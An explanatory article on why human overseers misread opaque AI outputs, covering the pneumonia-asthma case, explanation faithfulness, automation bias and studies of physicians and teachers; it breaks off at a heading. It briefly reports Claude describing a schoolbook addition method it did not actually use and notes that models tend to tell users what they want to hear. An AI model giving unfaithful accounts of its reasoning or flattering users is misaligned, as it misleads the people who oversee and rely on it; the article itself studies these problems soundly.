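# Opaque AI Reasoning and How Human Overseers Misread AI Outputs

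## What does it mean that an AI's reasoning is opaque to the person overseeing it?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence give a person, the reviewer or overseer, the task and the formal power to accept, correct or reject what the system produces. For example, a radiologist confirms or overrules a flagged scan, and a caseworker reads a risk score before deciding what to do about a family. The system is opaque to reviewers when they cannot tell from the information available to them why it produced a given output. Opacity depends on who is looking, so one model can be opaque to a doctor and clear to the engineer who built it. Opacity matters because it leaves room for misinterpretation, which is a reviewer's false belief about whether an output is right, what it means or what it is based on.

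*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the mid-1990s that shows how that can happen. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which learn large sets of internal weights from data and give a doctor only a score. A less accurate method produced plain rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients.

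A model trained on the outcomes of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This is badly wrong as medicine, but it was true of the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than average.

The researchers judged the networks too risky for a trial, so no doctor acted on the scores. But suppose a doctor had seen a low predicted probability of death for an asthmatic patient with pneumonia and sent the patient home. The score would have been a fair forecast of how such patients do when they get intensive care, but the doctor would have read it as a forecast of how this patient would do without it.

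Logistic regression, a simpler method with one weight per feature, had learned the same asthma pattern as the networks, but the researchers could fix it by changing a single number. They could also have fixed the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns they didn't know to look for. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody could check, so the project went ahead with logistic regression, even though on one dataset the networks had been far better at ranking patients by risk (0.86 against 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

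Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of these patients with a model that a person can read piece by piece:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, each $f_j$ is a curve showing what one feature adds to the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. About one patient in ten died, so the sum starts near −2.2, and a feature that adds 1 raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, and anyone could see this and delete the term. The same was true of the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. The curves don't show why the risk is lower, so explaining them takes knowledge of hospitals. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients with these conditions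 also got earlier and more aggressive care.

The doctor would have needed to know whether the score was right, what it measured, what it was based on, and when it stopped applying. The score was right as a prediction of what happened to past patients. It measured the risk of death under the care those patients had actually received, and in this case it was based on an asthma entry in the record. Once doctors rely on the score to decide who gets intensive care, the conditions that produced the low number no longer hold. A good accuracy figure would have reassured the doctor that the score was right, but it would not have explained the other three things.

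### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the scale of learned models. The distinction is useful mainly because each source needs a different remedy.

With secrecy, somebody knows how the system works and will not tell. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, treats this as the simplest form, since the barrier is a policy choice. A law can compel disclosure or let auditors in. Lack of skill is a different obstacle. The weights of a logistic regression are plain to a statistician and may mean nothing to a ward doctor who has them on the screen, and here training helps, or a colleague who can translate. (A junior radiologist who cannot read mammograms well has another problem altogether. That is a lack of skill in the subject, and it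 would trouble her reviews even if she understood the AI perfectly.)

The scale of a language model makes its reasoning opaque even to trained people with full access to it. Anthropic develops the language model Claude and can inspect every number in it. Yet Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies Claude learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers", because the model performs billions of computations for each word. At the time of the report, the tools Anthropic's researchers had built could trace only a fraction of this computation, and the researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

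Philosophers disagree about how deep this opacity is. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes systems that are opaque to the people they affect, systems that are opaque to the analysts who run them, and cases of "deep opacity", in which analysts could not possibly know what the system might do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise holds that language models are opaque in principle as well as in practice. If "in principle" means that no method could ever work, that claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's partial successes. The dispute makes little difference to a reviewer with a queue of cases, who cannot spend the hours of expert work that even a short prompt requires.

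*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes opacity about a model's predictions from opacity about the learning process behind them. It suggests that neural network training may be hard to understand for the same reasons as complex natural systems, including that small differences at the start can produce large ones later. In the pneumonia case, diagnosing the problem required seeing that asthma lowered the score and also finding out why training had produced that pattern. The cause was the hospitals' admission habits.

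### When the explanation is not what happened

Burrell's sources all leave the reviewer without an account of the output. In a fourth case the reviewer has one, and it is false.

An explanation is anything shown with an output to account for it, such as highlighted factors or a written rationale. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which either of these reflects what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For instance, developers can train a separate text generator on human-written explanations, and it will produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that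 they match the model's own.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59 and traced the computation. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. A reader who believed Claude's account would expect it to add numbers of any length reliably, since carrying works for any length, but the mechanism the researchers found doesn't guarantee that. Reasoning text can mislead in the same way, though how often it does so has to be measured.

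Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case. A judge given only a score would at least know that the reasons were missing. The judge also cannot detect the fault by reading the explanation carefully, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model.

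Better decisions by users would not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify, and they call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging it yes or no.

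### Four errors

The most obvious error is to accept a wrong output. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not compare radiologists who could see the reasons for a suggestion with those who could not, so it leaves open how much of the drop is due to opacity.

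Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces such errors to users who overlook signs of a mistake or rate the system above their own judgement. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, also covers omissions, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer with no bias towards machines may still accept a wrong output if they have only thirty seconds per case.

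The opposite error is underreliance, or rejecting a correct output. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI tool. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated the cases that needed it. They overruled the tool on 93 women it had correctly flagged for further tests. In 80 of these women, the cancer had originally been found only later, between screenings or at the next round.

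Some of those refusals look reasonable. The researchers knew the tumour's true location in 84 of the women, and the tool had not marked it correctly in 36 of them. A specialist who checked the marked spot and found nothing there had decent grounds to reject the recommendation, which was right even though the only visible reason for it was wrong. Scepticism was not a mistake overall, since arbitration in the study's AI arm raised the share of healthy women spared a recall from 88.2% to 96.8%.

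Researchers have long treated these two errors as a pair. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces them to Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation in 1997. Counting only one of them is misleading. Suppose a system gives 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and a reviewer accepts all 100. The reviewer makes 20 errors, all of them overreliance. A manager then tells the reviewer to be more sceptical. The reviewer can't tell which outputs are bad, so rejects 20 at random. On average, 4 of those are wrong and 16 are right. Overreliance errors fall from 20 to 16, but total errors rise from 20 to 32 because the reviewer has also rejected 16 correct outputs.

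The reviewer in this example has changed how convincing an output must seem before they accept it (their acceptance threshold), but they still cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all (their discrimination). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both discrimination and the willingness to act on it.

A reviewer can also misread a correct output, as the doctor with the asthma patient would have done. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, which is what the model predicts. Trusting the model more or less would not have helped the doctor much, because the doctor would still have misunderstood what the number predicted.

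The last error is to mistake the AI's judgment for one's own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were asked where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. For someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten, that means being right about three times in ten. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. The study tested memory for ideas, not the review of AI outputs, but a caseworker rereading a file could similarly take an assessment suggested by a model for her own earlier view and count it as a second opinion in the model's favour.

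### An older version of the problem

Engineers ran into much of this long before machine learning was common. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where a human operator monitors a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has no clear standard for judging the computer's decisions.

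The drawback of her remedy is that if a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even when better methods exist. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement starts.

Bainbridge treated opacity separately from other problems with monitoring a machine. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skill to take over. Checking the machine also adds work. In a 1980 study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the aid as well. A perfectly transparent system could cause all of these problems, so an experiment in which tired or unpractised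 people miss a machine's mistakes does not by itself show that opacity was the cause.

Her operators were better off in one respect. Engineers had specified the rules that their computers followed, so a baffled operator could, in principle, ask an engineer to explain later. The developers of a large language model cannot give such an explanation for most of what it does, but laws such as the EU's AI Act still call for human oversight.

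## Why would a reviewer accept or misread a result they do not understand?

A reviewer with an opaque output must accept it, reject it or spend time checking it. Checking takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University, who found this tendency across a wide range of tasks. But skipping a check can also be a sensible use of time, and simple arithmetic shows when.

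### What a check is worth

A reviewer gains from checking an output when

$$p \times L \times q > k$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong output, $q$ is the chance that the check finds the error, and $k$ is the effort the check takes. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, each wrong one takes 100 minutes to repair, and a check finds 60% of errors. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 = 3 minutes of repair work. If the reviewer can follow how the system got its answer, the check may take only two minutes, which is less than it saves. If the output is opaque and the reviewer has to redo the work, the check may take 20 minutes, and it would save time overall only if more than one output in three were wrong.

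Better systems make checking even harder to justify. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the same check is worth 36 seconds.

Opacity raises $k$, and it can also lower $q$, because the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Other causes of overreliance affect the calculation differently. A heavy workload makes each minute of checking harder to spare, even when the output is perfectly transparent. A reviewer who lacks skill in the subject will find fewer errors, and one who trusts the system too much will underestimate $p$. But reviewers can over-rely on a system without trusting it. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out, overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and saving time can be reason enough for it. An error may also harm someone other than the reviewer. A caseworker spends the 20 minutes herself, but most of the harm from a wrong score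 falls on a family, so she may skip checks that are well worth making.

The reasoning comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, applied it to AI advice. They propose that people weigh doing the task alone against verifying the AI's answer or just relying on it. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, most of whom had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also drew a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

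When people saw only the AI's answer, without an explanation, they accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference on either, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Writing the same path as directions ("left, up, right") made it harder to check and worked no better than giving the answer alone. In a follow-up with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

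The effect of the bonus is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't help deferring to machines. Still, a maze is close to an ideal case for this account, because it has one right answer and the drawn path always revealed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the results apply to high-stakes work or to questions without a clear answer. Real reviewers also have to guess $p$ and $q$, and an opaque system gives them little information for doing so.

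### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A reviewer who examines an output can still accept it when it is wrong, either because right and wrong outputs look alike to them or because they accept outputs on little evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, measures these two causes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well overseers detect errors.

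Let $H$ be the share of right outputs that a reviewer accepts and $F$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Discrimination, $d'$, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The acceptance threshold, $c$, is negative if the reviewer leans towards accepting and positive if they lean towards rejecting.

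Take an AI that is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who accepts 90% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. Now add a persuasive rationale to every output, and suppose the two rates rise to 95% and 81%. For 100 outputs, the results are:

| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 16.2 |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 16% | 18% |
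| Discrimination, $d'$ | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Threshold, $c$ | −0.90 | −1.26 |

With the rationale, the reviewer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a larger share of what they accept is wrong. Yet their total mistakes fall from 22 to about 20, because they reject fewer right outputs. A manager who measured only accuracy would conclude that the rationale had helped, although accepting everything would also produce 20 mistakes. If the reviewer's job is to stop wrong outputs, the rationale has done harm, because they now stop about 4 of the 20 instead of 6.

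Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those who worked alone. A bare recommendation lowered the threshold, $c$, by 0.19. The largest drop, 0.34, came when the recommendation included an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed clearly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. The experiment matches the worked example only loosely, because Benk and Miller measured how readily people reported a theme, not how readily they accepted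 the AI's answer.

People can also be too hard to convince. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. With the formulas above, these averages give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about +0.6, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. When the AI also gave explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either measure.

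Detailed reasoning can even make an overseer more likely to reject work, at least when the overseer is a language model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review another assistant's recommendations, with evidence of every error in plain view. The reviewing models caught nearly all the errors however much detail the assistant gave about its steps. But as the detail grew, some of them rejected more correct work. In the worst case, the share of correct work rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Human reviewers may react differently, but the result shows that a rationale's effect on the threshold for accepting work has to be measured rather than assumed.

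A strict threshold isn't always the right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold when someone is checking AI-assisted work. In slightly simpler notation, the reviewer should reject an output when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{right})} > \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{K_R}{K_W}$$

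where $K_R$ is the cost of rejecting a right output and $K_W$ the cost of accepting a wrong one. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the two mistakes cost the same, the warning signs must be more than four times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 99. If accepting a wrong output costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the figure for the first AI drops to 0.4, and the reviewer should sometimes reject an output even though the evidence leans in its favour. A readiness to accept therefore makes sense with an accurate system and cheap errors. A persuasive rationale does damage when it makes the reviewer readier to accept although neither the error rate nor the costs have changed.

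### What stands in for understanding

Reviewers who cannot see how a system reached its output can still see how well it is written, and may judge it by that. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that articulate prose used to be a fair clue to the writer's competence, because it took education and editing. A language model can produce such prose easily, whether or not the content is true.

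In one experiment, researchers asked 81 people without expertise in the topics to rate the truth of short academic summaries from 0 to 10. The researchers had made some of them up, including a history of silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". When the text carried no label, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a gap that could easily be chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". The experiment shows that readers couldn't spot the fabrications, but it can't show that polish convinced them, because all the texts were equally polished. The topic may also have affected the ratings, since the true text in the unlabelled condition was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha.

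*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on length and confident wording because it varied both. Its 301 participants estimated the chance that answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 were right. They gave higher estimates when the answer began with "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure", and when the explanation was long rather than short. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% by guessing.

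The models' internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations did so about 60% of the time. Some of that gap is a direct result of opacity, because the readers never saw those probabilities.

Reviewers may also judge a result they do not understand by its coherence. An account seems more credible when its steps fit together and agree with what the reviewer already believed. But every step can follow from a false premise, and language models' answers tend to match what users want to hear, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent colleague's. A reviewer who mentions a suspicion in the question and finds it repeated in the answer may have learned very little.

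Past accuracy is a better guide because it is evidence about $p$, but it gives every output in the queue the same score, so it cannot help a reviewer find the bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will get good results while merely complying with it.

A reviewer may also overestimate the system's past accuracy, because failures that go unnoticed aren't counted. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied 27,000 chatbot conversations and found that novices had failures that looked like successes more often than skilled users did. The reviewer in the table accepts about 92 of 100 outputs when they come with a rationale. Without later feedback, that reviewer could easily conclude that the system is right 92% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Each missed error would thus make later checks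 look less worthwhile, and with the loss and detection rate used earlier, a check would seem to be worth about 5 minutes when it is really worth 12.

### Filling in the reasons

People also supply their own reasons for a result. Suppose the doctor from the pneumonia example sees a low risk score for a patient with asthma. The doctor might guess that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and come to hospital early. This explanation is sensible and fits the score, and nothing on the screen contradicts it, so sending the patient home looks safe.

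A reviewer may still accept or misread a result when the system explains it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that when an explanation clashes with what people expect, they often find it easier to explain the difference away than to doubt the recommendation. Habits of conversation add to the problem, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a colleague reads a contract and names two risks, it is fair to assume that she saw no third one worth mentioning. A reader may assume the same when a language model lists two risks, but the model may have missed a third.

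Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that AI explanations often create "an illusion of understanding" in place of critical thought. His claim is plausible, but it is an expert's interpretation. Researchers know much less about how often reviewers invent a story that changes their decision than about the effect of length or confident wording.

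### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, even though finding it may take a long search. Many problems in computer science have the same property. For example, working out how to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long time, but checking a finished colouring is quick.

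Most explanations of AI outputs don't help people check whether the output is correct. A list of the factors that raised a defendant's risk score, for example, describes how the model works but doesn't help a judge check whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. However, five cases are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public.

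On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but a reader could still use the school method to confirm the answer. However, confirming that an answer is right does not show what it means or when the method will stop working, and the pneumonia doctor was wrong about both.

Verification also has limits as a way of catching errors:

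- It may work in only one direction. A path that crosses a wall proves that the path is bad, but the maze may still have a way out, and the reviewer has to look for it from scratch.
- The evidence can be genuine and the conclusion wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, when the review goes on to call the film terrible.
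- Some outcomes are still uncertain when the reviewer has to decide. No explanation can let a judge confirm today what a defendant will do next year.

People may also think they have verified something when they have not. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 study of people checking factual claims, found that the models helped except when they were convincingly wrong. People who had only their own knowledge reported low confidence. People given retrieved passages or model explanations reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on the claims they judged wrongly.

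Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They accept that explanations can help with debugging and auditing, as Caruana's readable model did with the asthma term.

### When accepting without understanding is reasonable

Judging reviewers only by outcomes makes every accepted error look like a failure. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical records and the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the reviewer should have followed the AI in one case and overruled it in the other, though nothing in the records distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the reviewer had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the reviewer would have alone.

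By that standard, it is reasonable to accept an output without understanding it if the system has a measured record on similar cases, conditions have not changed since, and the likely benefit of checking is too small to justify the effort. In the fake hotel review task that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, so participants had no good grounds for overruling it as often as they did. The pneumonia score would no longer meet the standard once doctors used it to decide on treatment.

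A reviewer who accepts outputs purely on the system's record catches none of its mistakes, so the two together do no better than the system alone. To catch mistakes, the reviewer needs to know where the system tends to fail, which is often easier to learn than how it works. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure. Experienced photographers leave it on most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong. Similarly, if a screening system rarely raises a false alarm but misses many cases, reviewers can accept its positive results and spend their time checking the negative ones.

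## How often do trained professionals accept wrong AI advice?

Many participants in the experiments described so far were volunteers with no training in the task. Professionals accept wrong advice at widely varying rates, though they should find errors more easily. At the low end, *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. At the high end, inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

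Most trials with professionals report average scores instead of acceptance rates, so it takes some arithmetic to see how much wrong advice got through.

### Planted errors in medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

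Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

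These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, a 14-point drop across all six cases means a 28-point drop on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so scores probably fell further among those who read the flawed advice. The 28-point drop does not measure how often participants accepted wrong advice, because the trial gave half marks for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, according to its registry entry on MedPath. A lower score can therefore reflect a second-best answer as well as a wrong one.

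The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may have come from good advice raising the first group's scores rather than wrong advice lowering the second group's. It had no untrained group either, so Qazi and colleagues showed that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but they could not show whether the training helped.

McKnight's Senior Living reports on another trial that did measure clinicians working alone. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one.

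Physicians may copy less from an AI in daily practice than in experiments like these. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, where a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial offers little evidence of how physicians respond to them.

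### Learning from outcomes

A professional who accepts a wrong output may later discover the error and trust the system less. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians trust a system less when they see evidence of its error immediately.

Researchers used an online survey platform to recruit people who worked as doctors, and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

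In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 different physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (truth: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
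| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (truth: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The effect sizes were 0.91 and 0.95 for giving the drug and 0.70 and 0.69 for the ratings. These are Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two labels divided by how much that difference varied among physicians. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the first experiment, the physicians gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 points, following the label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

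The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment they treated nearly everyone with the favourable label, so on average they saw only about three such patients go without the drug. That is too few to tell how many would have recovered anyway, so a rating of 69.5 is not unreasonable. They saw about 13 patients with the unfavourable label go without the drug, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

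The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients and left about 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate, give or take roughly 12 points of chance variation. Ratings of 47 and 68 are far outside that range.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, even though it did not present the classification as an AI's work, so the problem may be authoritative labels in general. In the first experiment, the physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability had no clear effect on how they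 used the drug.

### Grading with an answer key

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers responded differently to the same wrong advice when it was attributed to an AI instead of a person. Each teacher saw one student's answers with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly labeled as coming from a colleague or an AI grader. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the proper grade. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous.

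When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.59 points from the proper grade if they believed it came from an AI, compared with 1.39 points if they believed it came from a colleague. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report a 22% effect of the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

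If teachers had left the harsh grade unchanged, the gap would have been 3 points. On the plain averages, they removed about 54% of the error when it carried a colleague's name and 47% when it carried the AI's. The label mattered, but teachers left about half of the error in place under either one. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians at every level of expertise were also susceptible to inaccurate advice on chest X-rays, which was attributed to either an AI or a human radiologist. Some apparent automation bias is probably a general tendency to accept advice from any source.

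The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less able and less fair than a human colleague. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the AI's perceived ability and responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with those low ratings. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger, postgraduate-educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge the AI's harsh grades.

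The stakes were low, since the only incentive was a €0.50 charitable donation per completed survey. The stakes are higher in law, but the evidence is weaker. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves gave courts AI-drafted submissions with invented sources. Nobody has counted how many AI-drafted submissions were sound, or how many invented sources lawyers caught before filing, so the database shows that such errors reach courts but not how often.

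### Rejecting correct advice

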